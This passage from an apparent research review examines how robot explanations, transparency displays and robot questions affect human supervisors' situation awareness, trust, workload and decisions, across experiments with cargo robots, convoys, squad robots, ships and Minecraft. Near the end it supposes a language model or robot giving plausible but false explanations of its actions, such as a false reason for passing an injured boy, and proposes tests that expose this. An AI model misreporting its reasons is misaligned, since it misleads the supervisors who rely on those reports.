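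### Questions that the robot does not need answered

A supervisor can ignore even a well-worded explanation more easily than a question. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023) proposed in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?* that robots should sometimes ask for advice they do not need, to keep people attentive. They call this performative autonomy, because the robot acts less autonomous than it is.

In an online test of the idea, 264 people monitored a robot moving cargo on a simulated space station. Every 80 seconds the robot found a storage berth blocked. It either solved the problem without comment, asked the person to approve or reject a proposed solution, or asked them to choose between several solutions. Participants also had to repeat or remember numbers in another window, which made it hard to watch the robot all the time. Now and then the researchers blanked the screen and asked which of three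 berths was blocked.

| Robot's behaviour | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Acted silently | 44% |
| Asked a yes-or-no question | 60% |
| Asked the person to choose | 62% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent. The questions raised awareness by roughly two thirds of a standard deviation and did not increase reported workload, even when the number task was hard.

These participants were supervisors, so the result applies to supervisors more directly than Verhagen's does. But Roy and colleagues compared questions only with silence, not with statements or explanations. A question about what to do with cargo also draws attention to the blocked berth, and a plain announcement might have done that equally well. The awareness question tested only perception, since it did not require people to predict anything.

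In a second experiment, with 318 people, the robot had faults it did not detect. It sometimes misjudged which berth was blocked, and it chose the wrong place for the cargo in at least three of five cases. This time the benefit depended on workload and the type of question. When the number task was hard, people who had to choose between solutions answered 57 per cent of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 38 per cent both for people with a silent robot and for those asked yes-or-no questions. When the number task was easy, people with the silent robot did best, at 59 per cent, while those asked yes-or-no questions scored 34 per cent, about the level of guessing.

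Yes-or-no questions also led to worse decisions. People answered 54 per cent of them correctly and took 16 seconds on average, compared with 78 per cent and nine seconds when they had to choose between solutions. Roy and colleagues point out that a person who receives a faulty proposal has to work out the right answer, compare it with the proposal, reject the proposal and then choose again. The proposal may also have misled people about which berth was blocked. Explanations can mislead people in the same way, because a robot that has misperceived the situation will explain its decision using the wrong facts.

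*Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency*, by Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, reports a later experiment that included the missing comparison with statements. It analysed data from 76 people who played a game in which a robot collected coloured resources for them to spend. Every 50 seconds the robot asked them to choose the next colour, asked them to confirm its own choice, or simply announced what it would collect. Each person experienced all three.

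In this game, awareness was almost identical whichever style the robot used (88, 89 and 87 per cent), and the data supported a model without an effect of style about 12 times as strongly as one with it. Workload was higher when the robot asked people to choose than when it made an announcement (46 against 41 out of 100).

That does not refute the first experiment. The awareness questions were about which resource was most plentiful, and a panel on the screen showed estimates of this for most of the game. Scores were near 90 per cent, so there was little room for improvement. Sousa Silva and colleagues add that their robot sent messages more often than Roy's, and that their participants did not have to switch between windows. A robot's questions probably help most when something else is competing for the supervisor's attention, but frequent questions also compete for it.

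The participants were also more like partners than Roy's. They needed the resources to progress in the game, so they had a reason to follow the robot whether or not it asked them anything. This fits the high awareness among Verhagen's participants with the shared list.

Unlike an explanation, a question also lets the person's answer change what the robot does, which bears on perceived control. *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which presents a questionnaire on how autonomous a robot seems, reports that participants in the resource game rated the robot's autonomy at 4.1 out of 7 when it let them choose, 4.4 when it asked for confirmation and 4.9 when it made announcements. They thought the robot that asked was less able to make its own choices and work without human intervention. People who see a robot this way may well feel more in control of it, but participants were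 not asked about this.

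## Supervising teams of unmanned vehicles: showing plans, reasons and predicted outcomes

A person who supervises several unmanned vehicles cannot follow each one closely. She often works with an agent that plans for the whole team, and her main task is to decide whether to approve its plans. Many experiments on such agents use a US Army Research Laboratory model that sorts the information on the supervisor's screen into three levels.

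### Three levels of information on one screen

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the SAT model, which divides transparency into three levels. At the first level, the agent shows its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. At the second, it shows its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. At the third, it shows the outcomes it predicts, the chance of success and how uncertain these predictions are.

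Suppose a supervisor guards a harbour with a drone, a patrol boat and a ground vehicle. An unknown vessel is heading for the fuel dock, and the agent proposes a response:

| SAT level | On the screen | Awareness it should support | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrol boat is at the north pier. Proposal: send it to the fuel dock through the inner channel | Perception | Which vehicle does the agent want to send? |
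| 2 | Wind is too strong for the drone. The inner channel is shorter than the outer route | Comprehension | Why not the drone? |
| 3 | Arrival in 6 minutes, give or take 2. Chance of arriving before the vessel: 80 per cent | Projection | When will the patrol boat arrive? |

The SAT levels describe the information on the screen, and the supervisor's own level of awareness may be lower or higher. She may miss the predicted arrival time because she is reading a message about the ground vehicle. Or she may read it and correctly answer "in six minutes" without having made a prediction of her own. If a barge then blocks the inner channel, a supervisor who has understood the plan realises that the boat must take the longer route and will probably arrive too late, while one who has only memorised the number has to wait for the agent to update it. An experienced supervisor might estimate the arrival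 time from the map even if the agent predicted nothing.

In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues point out that a display can skip a level. In an emergency, the supervisor may be able to decide from the proposed action and its predicted outcome alone, so the agent can leave out its reasons.

Without the agent's reasons, however, a supervisor may miss a better option. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an agent that plans around a constraint the supervisor knows is unimportant. In the harbour example, the supervisor may have just heard that the wind has dropped. She can then send the faster drone, but she will probably think of it only if the screen shows that the agent ruled it out because of the wind.

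### Better choices between plans

A supervisor can mistakenly accept a bad plan from an agent or reject a good one. Chen and colleagues expect a transparent display to reduce both mistakes. They do not expect it to raise trust in every case, because a supervisor who learns how unreliable an agent is should trust it less. Higher trust therefore does not prove that a display works. Higher awareness does not prove it either, since a supervisor can know exactly where a patrol boat is going and still approve a plan that leaves the rest of the harbour unguarded.

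*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who gave orders to a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant used three displays. One showed basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed projected outcomes and uncertainty. In three of the eight missions with each display, the agent's first choice was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent.

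People chose better plans when the display showed more information. They also trusted the agent more and found it more usable, with no increase in workload or response time. This is the most favourable result for the SAT model, but Mercado and colleagues did not test situation awareness. People may have chosen better because they could predict the outcomes, or because the listed reasons made it obvious what the agent had overlooked.

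Trust rose even though the agent was wrong equally often with all three displays. This increase need not be a problem if people also became better at spotting the agent's bad plans. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that when an agent shows its uncertainty, people can come to trust its ability to detect its limits.

### A convoy adviser that gives reasons

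*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) looked more closely at when people accept bad advice. In each of its two experiments, 60 people, aged about 21 on average, guided a simulated convoy through a city. The convoy consisted of the participant's own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. Icons on a map marked possible dangers, such as a roadside bomb, and messages from a commander confirmed some and cleared others.

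An agent called RoboLeader suggested six detours in each of three half-hour missions, and the participant had to accept or reject each one. Two of the six were wrong. Participants also had to spot hostile figures on the vehicles' camera feeds and answer questions from the commander. A message of some kind arrived about every 30 seconds.

Each experiment compared three versions of RoboLeader, with 20 people per version:

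- Notice only: it recommended a detour without giving a reason.
- Reason: it also named the danger, such as a possible roadside bomb.
- Reason and time: it added how many hours ago it had received the information.

In the first experiment, the map showed dangers on the planned route only, and participants learned beforehand that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map showed dangers on both routes. When RoboLeader gave reasons, it listed all these dangers and rated the weight of each in its recommendation as high, medium or low.

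The percentages below come from the average numbers of errors that Wright and colleagues report:

| Experiment and version | Bad advice rejected | Good advice accepted | Decision time | Projection score | Trust (12–84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: notice only | 46% | 93% | 7.6 s | 1.9 | 58.6 |
| 1: reason | 81% | 91% | 7.5 s | 3.9 | 54.4 |
| 1: reason and time | 56% | 94% | 8.1 s | 6.2 | 61.6 |
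| 2: notice only | 83% | 69% | 10.9 s | 2.9 | 51.0 |
| 2: reason | 85% | 68% | 12.5 s | 0.5 | 51.8 |
| 2: reason and time | 75% | 74% | 12.5 s | 2.0 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, people who received a reason accepted an average of 1.1 of the six bad suggestions, compared with 3.3 for people who received only a notice (p = .001). Of the eight people who accepted all six bad suggestions, six had received only a notice. Reasons did not slow people down or make them significantly more likely to reject good suggestions.

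Reasons probably helped because participants could check them. If RoboLeader recommends a detour because of a possible bomb, and the commander has just reported that the bomb is gone, the participant can connect the two. A recommendation without a reason gives the participant no clue which of the many messages matters.

In the second experiment, people's responses to advice did not differ significantly between the three versions. One likely explanation is that the fuller map already showed the dangers that RoboLeader listed. Reasons also added little information in the Minecraft study by Chiou and colleagues, where people could see the debris on the robot's camera feed. With groups of 20, the second experiment may also have been too small to reveal a modest benefit.

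The fuller map changed people's decisions even when RoboLeader gave no reasons. In the notice-only groups, people rejected 83 per cent of bad advice in the second experiment, compared with 46 per cent in the first. But they also rejected 31 per cent of good advice, compared with 7 per cent, so they made slightly fewer correct decisions overall (13.2 out of 18, compared with 14.1). They were more willing to overrule RoboLeader but not clearly better at telling when it was wrong. The second task was also harder, because people had to weigh the dangers of two routes. Still, the comparison shows that a high rate of rejecting bad advice means little unless we also know how much good advice people reject.

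### Why more information led to worse decisions

Adding the time of the report undid much of the benefit that reasons had brought in the first experiment. People who saw the time accepted an average of 2.7 bad suggestions, more than twice as many as those who received only the reason (p = .016).

Wright and colleagues' workload measures give little support to their expectation that too much information would overload people. People who saw the time did not report a significantly higher overall workload in either experiment. In the first, they reported less time pressure (46 against 62 out of 100) and less frustration (34 against 49) than people who received only the reason, although neither difference met the stricter threshold that Wright and colleagues set for testing several ratings at once.

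Their preferred explanation is that the timing was ambiguous. Participants learned when RoboLeader had received its information, but nobody told them how to use this. A six-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date, or the bomb might still be there. A busy person who cannot tell which is true may go along with the agent.

The time could also have made the recommendation look better founded than it was. Participants who saw the time trusted RoboLeader more than those who received only the reason (p = .029). Telling half of the participants how to use the times would have helped to separate this explanation from ambiguity, because clear instructions should remove the ambiguity but not the impression that the recommendation was well founded.

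It is less certain that adding the time does harm than that giving a reason helps. In the second experiment, too, people who saw both the reason and the time accepted more bad advice than people who saw only the reason (1.5 suggestions against 0.9), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that extra information can backfire therefore comes mainly from one comparison between two groups of 20.

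The reasons also affected people differently. In the second experiment, Wright and colleagues used a questionnaire to identify people who tend to become complacent around automation. These people rejected about as much bad advice as the others when the agent gave no reasons, but less when it did. Explanations may mainly help people who are already inclined to check the agent.

Ratings of trust and usability would have been a poor guide to the best design. In the first experiment, the people who judged RoboLeader's advice most accurately gave it the lowest scores on both. A designer who relied on these ratings would have removed the reasons or added the times, and either change would have led people to accept more bad advice.

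### Higher awareness with worse supervision

Even more surprisingly, the group that saw the times in the first experiment accepted far more bad advice despite having the highest average projection score. On the awareness measures, projection tended to rise with each addition to RoboLeader's messages (p = .041 for the trend), though the overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = .067). The group that saw the times also scored higher on perception than the group that received only the reason (p = .019).

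The questions explain part of this. They covered people and objects around the convoy, the reasons for the participant's own choices, and threats further along the route. None covered what RoboLeader would recommend next, so the projection score measures how well participants foresaw the convoy's situation, not how well they could predict the agent. The questions also appeared while the mission continued and the screen remained visible, so participants could look up some of the answers, which a freeze-probe test prevents.

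Wright and colleagues suspect that people who left the route to RoboLeader had more time to look at their surroundings. If so, their awareness improved because they neglected the decisions they were supposed to make. Similarly, the harbour supervisor could learn more about passing ships by approving every plan without reading it.

In the second experiment, none of the three levels of awareness differed significantly between the versions. Projection was highest in the notice-only group, so the trend from the first experiment did not recur.

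### A robot that travels with soldiers

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. It plans its own movements, and a soldier keeps track of it on a display. In an early study, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor the robot, 15 with each of three displays. The simplest display showed the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications in green, yellow or red. The second added zones that could help or harm the robot, such as rough ground or areas where an enemy was jamming radio signals. The third added the robot's prediction of its state at the end of the route, and faded the icons of uncertain zones.

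The main analysis covered the four questions that all groups could answer, and the displays made little difference to the average scores, which were 78, 78 and 76 per cent. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, people with the simplest display scored 31 per cent, compared with 86 and 79 per cent in the other groups, but the simplest display did not show the zones that had caused the fall. Boyce and colleagues considered such questions unfair to that group and left them out of the comparison.

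The study provides almost no evidence on whether the predictions helped. Participants answered eight questions, including which resources were green, which hazard the robot had last passed through and how often it had stopped. None clearly required them to predict anything, such as the robot's condition at the end of the route.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that did test projection. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring a robot that was carrying supplies to a meeting point. Each person used four displays. The first showed the robot's current state and plans, and the second added the main reason for its choice, such as saving time. The third also showed the robot's predicted resource use and arrival time, and the fourth marked uncertain information.

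Adding the predictions improved projection and comprehension, but not perception. Projection was better with the third display than with either of the first two. Comprehension was better with the third display than with the second, even though both showed the same motive. Perhaps a motive is easier to understand next to its expected result. For example, if the robot crosses open ground to save time, a predicted arrival four minutes earlier shows how much time the route should save.

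The gains were modest. The choice of display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores. As in the Delft rescue experiment, people may have answered some projection questions by repeating what they had just read on the display.

People trusted the robot most with the third display, and marking uncertain information improved neither trust nor awareness. Workload did not differ between the displays.

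The early study compared separate groups of only 15 people, whereas Selkowitz and colleagues compared each participant's scores across all four displays. Their design makes small differences between displays easier to detect, because someone who is generally good at such tasks scores higher with all four. This difference in design and the questions about the future may together explain why only the later study found a clear gain.

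### Ship navigators and nuclear operators

Most of these participants were students or other young adults who had just learned the task. Professionals already know which information matters and may be able to predict much without help. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe studied this for ships that avoid collisions by themselves. He first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor would need to know, then developed displays in workshops with five navigators.

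In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. The researchers started from the navigators' own work, which may have helped them avoid the kind of ambiguous detail that caused trouble in the convoy. However, supervising a ship involves more than interpreting traffic on a screen, including long periods when nothing happens.

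*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports on three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, transparency helped crews work with local automation, such as the controllers and protective systems of individual components. The benefits did not appear in the third experiment, in which an agent carried out operating procedures itself and separate displays showed what it was doing.

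That third arrangement is the closest to supervising an autonomous robot. The crews had to follow an agent's work on its own displays, much as one Delft participant had to look back and forth between the robot and its explanations. But the agent also took over tasks that the crews would otherwise have done, so the position of the displays may not explain the difference.

### How often transparency helps, and what it costs

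Van de Merwe also carried out a systematic review of 17 experiments on transparency. Overall, transparency appeared to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its actions. But the effects varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display.

The results of the experiments described above vary in the same way. Of the five that tested awareness, the later squad-robot study and the ship study reported effects, the first convoy experiment had mixed results, and the early squad-robot study and the second convoy experiment found no convincing gain. These five are not a representative sample, and the early squad-robot study hardly tested projection, so two out of five is not a reliable success rate.

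Other reviews and meta-analyses have linked transparency to more accurate use of automation, again without slower decisions or higher perceived workload. This supports showing people an agent's reasoning, but it is only indirect evidence about awareness, because people can score higher on projection while making worse use of advice, as the first convoy experiment showed.

Surprisingly, workload did not rise, even though every extra line takes time to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, but thought predictions could offset part of the increase by sparing people calculations. For example, the harbour supervisor no longer has to work out the arrival time from the boat's speed and route. People can also avoid the extra work by not reading the extra lines, as some did in the triage and Delft studies.

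Extra information may impair supervisors' performance without raising their workload ratings. In the second convoy experiment, people who received reasons with times spotted 40 hostile figures on average, compared with 48 for those who received reasons alone (p = .052). Wright and colleagues think the extra information may have overwhelmed participants, although they did not report a higher workload. A supervisor who spends longer reading about one vehicle may overlook what is happening to another without feeling any busier.

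Some studies do find that extra information has direct drawbacks. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Helldin and colleagues found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people identify targets correctly and increased their trust, but also raised their workload and slowed their decisions. Whether the information is worth showing depends on the time available. The harbour supervisor can take ten more seconds to decide if the vessel is six minutes away, but perhaps not if it is already at the dock.

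### Perceived control went unmeasured

None of these experiments with vehicle teams, convoys, squad robots or ships measured perceived control. The convoy task would have been well suited to measuring it, because participants could reject a detour, whereas the Delft participants could only watch the robot carry out its choice.

A questionnaire like the one in Delft might still have given misleading results. In the first convoy experiment, people who saw the time of each report felt somewhat less time pressure and frustration than those who received only the reason. They might well have agreed that keeping an overview was simple and that they were comfortable with the decisions, even though they let RoboLeader send the convoy on more needless detours. The people who most often overruled its bad advice might have reported having less control than the others, although they exercised more.

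## Comparing kinds of explanation: a building game and a spaceflight simulator

The displays for vehicle teams mostly combined layers of information, which makes it hard to tell what each kind of explanation contributes. The right kind should depend on what the supervisor needs to know. A supervisor who has lost sight of a robot needs its position, while one who is about to close a corridor needs to know how the robot would react. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (2022) takes this approach, drawing on human factors research into people's information needs, workload and trust.

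### Status messages and decision trees

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, compared a short message with a complete decision rule. A person and a simulated robot worked together on a house in Minecraft. The robot collected wood and stone and made tools and planks, but only the person could build. The robot chose its actions with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

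In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions, in random order:

- No explanation: the screen showed the game from the person's viewpoint and from the robot's.
- Status message: short phrases also named the robot's current action and what it took the person to be doing.
- Decision tree: the screen showed the robot's decision trees instead, with the active branches highlighted.

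These participants only watched, so their position was close to that of the supervisors in Delft. Every two minutes, the researchers ran a freeze-probe test with three multiple-choice questions for each level of awareness. The table compares both explanations with no explanation:

| Level | Example question | Status message | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant gain | No significant gain |
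| Comprehension | True or false: the robot takes into account whether the person is crafting | Better (p < .05) | Better (p < .001) |
| Projection | If the person repeats the current action, what will the robot do next? | No significant gain | Better (p < .05) |

Paleja and colleagues report in a supplement that the tree also led to better comprehension than the status message. Perception did not improve, probably because people could already see from the robot's point of view.

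Only the tree improved projection compared with no explanation, and the gain was modest. We calculate from the reported statistics that the type of explanation accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in projection scores, after setting aside differences between people. The paper reports no significant difference in projection between the tree and the status message, so the tree's advantage over the message is less certain.

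The questions somewhat favoured the tree. Most of the comprehension questions were about which actions the robot could take and which facts it considered, and a tree lists both. Four of the six projection questions were about the conditions that would make the robot take a certain action, such as making a pickaxe, and participants could answer these by remembering a branch. Since the same kinds of question came up every two minutes, participants also had time to learn which parts of the tree to study.

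Still, this tests projection better than asking people to repeat an announcement. The tree did not state the robot's next action, so anyone using the tree to predict it had to work it out.

### Working out the next action

Suppose the robot uses this tree, which is invented but has the same size as the ones in the experiment:

- Are there fewer than four pieces of wood in the chest?
  - Yes: is the person chopping wood?
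    - Yes: mine cobblestone.
    - No: chop birch.
  - No: does the robot have a pickaxe?
    - Yes: mine andesite, another kind of stone.
    - No: make a pickaxe.

The robot is chopping birch because the chest holds two pieces of wood, the person is building, and the robot has no pickaxe. Its status message reads "Chopping birch wood". A supervisor understands the message at a glance, but she may be wrong if she assumes that the robot will carry on chopping.

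With the tree, she can work out what the robot will do next. After each action, the robot keeps two pieces of any material and puts the rest in the chest. If it cuts six pieces, it will add four to the chest, which will then hold six. The answer to the top question will then be no, and since the robot has no pickaxe, it will make one.

To work that out, she had to estimate how much wood the robot would bring back, remember what it keeps, check whether it had a pickaxe and follow two branches of the tree. Suppose this takes six seconds and reading the status message takes one. If the robot makes 60 decisions during a build and she checks every one, using the tree takes five minutes longer than reading the messages. Someone who is also building gets that time back only if her predictions save her work, such as a trip for wood that the robot is about to fetch.

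She can also see from the tree how to influence the robot. If she takes three of the six pieces out of the chest and keeps building, the robot will chop birch again instead of making a pickaxe. One of Paleja's projection questions was what the human player should do to get the robot to chop wood. She could not learn this from an announcement of the robot's next action. Such knowledge could matter for perceived control, because a person who knows which facts trigger an action can sometimes change those facts. However, neither of Paleja's studies measured perceived control, and people who were only watching could not have used the knowledge.

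Even someone who reads the tree perfectly can make a wrong prediction. Paleja's robot used a second tree to infer what the person was doing, and acted on the result. If it mistook the person's building for chopping, it would leave to mine cobblestone when the person expected it to fetch birch. The robot also switched action trees as the house progressed, using five in all, so a prediction could fail just after a switch.

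### Explanations during the work

In the second study, 30 people aged 18 to 23 built the house, which had four levels and 89 parts. Each participant first built it alone, then with the robot once under each of the three conditions, in random order. Participants believed they were working with three different robots, although all three ran the same program. Half saw explanations of the robot's actions only, and the other half also saw what the robot inferred they were doing.

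Paleja and colleagues noticed two clusters in the times people had needed to build the house alone. They called the 17 faster people experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Everyone had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, so even the novices knew the game.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status message than with no explanation or with the tree. The tree, which had been best for awareness in the first study, was no better for them than no explanation. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. Experts who also saw the robot's inference about them took longer than those who saw only explanations of its actions.

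Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more time attending to the explanations than they gained from understanding the robot better. The explanations probably added little, because the researchers had tuned the robot in a pilot with 30 people until it was highly collaborative, and an experienced player could guess most of what a sensible helper would do. A supervisor needs explanations most when the robot does something that does not look sensible, such as driving past an injured boy, and nothing in the building game resembled that.

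The experts' slowdown is also less certain than it looks. The test has 33 degrees of freedom, as we would expect if the analysis compared each of an expert's two builds with explanations to their build without them, and treated the resulting 34 differences as independent. But two differences from the same person share a baseline. If they correlate at 0.5, the p-value rises from about .04 to about .1. The researchers split participants into novices and experts after looking at the data, which is another reason to repeat the study.

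The second study also did not test whether awareness caused the changes in speed. The researchers measured awareness only in the first study, to avoid interrupting people while they built. They infer that the novices benefited from better comprehension, but the people who built the house may have absorbed much less of the display than those who only watched. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the conditions, as in most of the vehicle experiments, and the researchers did not record how long people looked at the explanations.

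Speed is also an incomplete measure of good supervision. Studying the tree slows a builder down, but it may help a supervisor catch an error. The second study counted the time lost to studying the tree, but participants had little chance to benefit from catching errors.

### Preferred explanations and useful ones

A designer going by participants' ratings would have chosen the tree. Compared with the robot that gave no explanation, people rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent, felt closer to it, thought it had more positive traits as a teammate, and felt more strongly that they were working towards shared goals. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, even though explanations affected the two groups' speed differently. The status message significantly improved only the ratings of closeness.

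The robot that people rated best gave the kind of explanation that was also best for awareness in the first study, but that explanation did not make teams faster. People rated the robot rather than the explanation, and the awareness scores came from a different group. To compare preference with awareness properly, researchers need to measure both in the same people.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026), by Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, compares types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator and measures both situation awareness and preference, along with performance, workload and trust. With such data, researchers can check whether each person did better with the explanation they preferred, which averages may hide. Suppose half the operators prefer a status message but predict better with a tree, and the other half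 prefer the tree but predict better with the message. The two explanations would have the same average scores for preference and projection, even though every operator preferred the one that helped them less.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* compares basic and advanced explanations for people who diagnose spacecraft faults with the help of an AI. Performance fell when the diagnosis was uncertain, and advanced explanations helped most in those cases. This fits the building game, where experts who could already guess what the robot would do gained nothing from more detail. An explanation may be worth the time it takes when a person cannot otherwise tell what is going on. However, the spacecraft study evaluated performance, trust, reliance, satisfaction and confidence, so it does not show whether advanced explanations improved any level of awareness.

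People often like explanations that compare one option with another. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants supervised a collision-avoidance system for ships and saw its proposed manoeuvre next to alternatives. They found these contrastive explanations satisfying and said the comparison helped them understand the system, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. One participant said the alternatives had made it easier to accept a proposed manoeuvre. This helps when the manoeuvre is good, but it would be a serious drawback if the comparison also made a bad manoeuvre look good.

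More demanding explanations can also bring benefits. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares explanations for people who sort computer security alerts. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, but they took longer to use and brought the highest workload. Explanations in ordinary language led to the fastest decisions and raised trust, although novices tended to trust them too much. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether a designer values accuracy more than speed and trust.

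In Delft, Zhang and Kap also found that people preferred certain explanations, but neither could show that those explanations improved situation awareness more. Satisfaction is worth measuring because it may determine whether people keep an explanation switched on, but it cannot replace a test of what they know.

### Displays designed for one level of awareness

If different explanations support different levels of awareness, designers should be able to build a display for each level. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) tried this in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They used the SAT model, which sorts information into what an agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

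In the online game, 180 people shot at missiles to defend cities. Thirty per cent of the missiles were not heading for a city, and drifting clouds hid part of the screen. An agent could do the aiming, but a fifth of its decisions were wrong, and the player could take over at any time. Everyone played without help, with only the agent, with only an explanatory display, and with both. Each of six groups of 30 people used a different display.

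The results below come from the sessions with a display but no aiming agent. The changes are percentage-point differences from the same people's results without help. Precision is the share of hit missiles that were real threats.

| Display | Intended level | What people saw | Threats hit | Precision | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat shapes | 1 | Red triangles on threats, green shapes on harmless missiles | −1 | −1 | 3.3 |
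| Priority numbers | 1 | Numbers showing which missiles to target | +4 | +5 | 3.7 |
| Threat priority | 2 | Larger, more solid red squares on more important threats | +7 | +1 | 4.3 |
| Missile paths | 2 | Where each missile was heading | +3 | +5 | 4.8 |
| Agent's plan | 3 | Lines joining the targets in the agent's order | −9 | −1 | 4.1 |
| Performance graph | 3 | Current performance and whether it was rising | 0 | +2 | 4.3 |

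Self-rated awareness did not differ significantly between the displays, either without the aiming agent (p = .26) or with it (p = .08). Daronnat and colleagues measured awareness with a short version of SART and did not test what people knew, so the experiment cannot show whether a display designed to support projection improved projection.

Some of the displays also match their intended level only loosely. The performance graph is meant to support projection, but a player who sees her results improving still does not know which missile the agent will aim at next. The lines joining the targets help more with prediction, yet people with this display hit fewer threats than they had without help. A likely reason is that no agent was aiming in those sessions, so the lines showed a plan that nobody was carrying out. They may have distracted people from finding good targets.

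The plan was more relevant when the agent was aiming. People who saw it left more of the aiming to the agent than people who saw the threat shapes (p = .0004), and trusted the agent more (p = .0039). The evidence for the difference in trust is weaker than it looks. A strict correction for the 15 possible pairs of displays would raise the p-value to about .06. The reported statistic also fits 60 ratings from each group of 30, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people.

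Daronnat and colleagues also contrast prescriptive displays, which steer people towards a choice, with descriptive ones, which inform their own choice. They conclude that descriptive displays worked better, although an earlier passage in their discussion favours prescriptive ones. In their results, the descriptive priority numbers and missile paths brought the largest gains in precision, but the prescriptive threat-priority display brought the largest gain in threats hit.

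The threat shapes were also prescriptive, but the comparison is unfair to them. The group that used them already had a precision of about 93 per cent without help, compared with 82 to 85 per cent in the other groups, so it had much less room to improve. With the display, its precision was 92 per cent, still the highest of any group.

### When an explanation is plausible but false

Paleja's explanations showed the robot's actual decision rule and its output. The tree on the screen was the rule, and the status message was the output. In Daronnat's displays, the shapes, numbers, squares and lines showed the agent's classifications and choices but not the rule behind them. The missile paths showed facts about the missiles, and the graph showed results.

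An explanation can accurately show what an agent believes even when the belief is false. For example, if an agent mistakes a harmless missile for a threat, a red triangle on that missile reflects the agent's belief. A supervisor can then predict that the agent will shoot, and if she can see the missile's path, she can also notice the mistake.

An explanation that misstates the machine's rule is more harmful to projection. Suppose a language model writes the building robot's explanations from watching it, without access to its tree. The model might write, "I am chopping birch because the chest is short of wood. I always restock wood first." The first sentence is true but incomplete, and the second is false because the robot mines cobblestone instead when the person is chopping wood. But as long as the person keeps building, everything the robot does will fit the explanation.

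Suppose a supervisor believes this false explanation but otherwise understands the tree. She will correctly predict the robot's action on three of the four branches. If each branch comes up equally often, she will score 75 per cent on questions about the next action, while someone guessing among the four actions will score 25 per cent. The explanation has raised her projection score 50 points above guessing, but on the fourth branch she will always be wrong, whereas the guesser will be right a quarter of the time.

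A higher projection score therefore does not prove that an explanation is accurate. The errors are also hard for the supervisor to notice, because each correct prediction gives her another reason to believe the explanation. She discovers them only when the situation changes so that the real rule and the false one predict different actions. In a rescue, this could be when she most needs to know what the robot will do.

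Fluent wording could make this problem worse. Novices in the security study showed excessive trust when given explanations in ordinary language, although that study involved no robots. The physicians in Vienna also trusted the system with randomly generated charts more. Neither result measures projection, but both suggest that people do not reliably notice when an explanation deserves less trust.

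Explanations can also be inaccurate by design. Paleja and colleagues wrote their trees by hand, as stand-ins for the readable models that machine-learning methods can produce. If a robot runs on a large neural network instead, an engineer may give the supervisor a small tree that only approximates it. Suppose the tree matches the network's choice nine times out of ten, and the mismatches are independent. A supervisor who reads the tree perfectly will have a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of predicting three actions in a row correctly, but only a 35 per cent chance of predicting ten. The tree may therefore be accurate enough for predicting the next action but not for planning many actions ahead.

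Researchers can test for this by asking about situations where the machine would not behave as the explanation suggests. In the building game, they could pause while the chest is short of wood and the person is chopping, ask a question at that point, and score it separately. Engineers can look for such situations in a simulator by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the robot's action changes as the explanation implies.

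The same check would expose a false explanation in the hypothetical rescue mission. If the robot reports that it passed the boy because rubble blocked the way, when it actually did so because the man in the basement is more badly hurt, the supervisor will wrongly expect it to turn back once a crew clears the rubble. An engineer can test the explanation by removing the rubble in a simulator, where the robot will still drive on to the basement.

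## Firefighting robots: explanations, the power to override and a test with a physical robot

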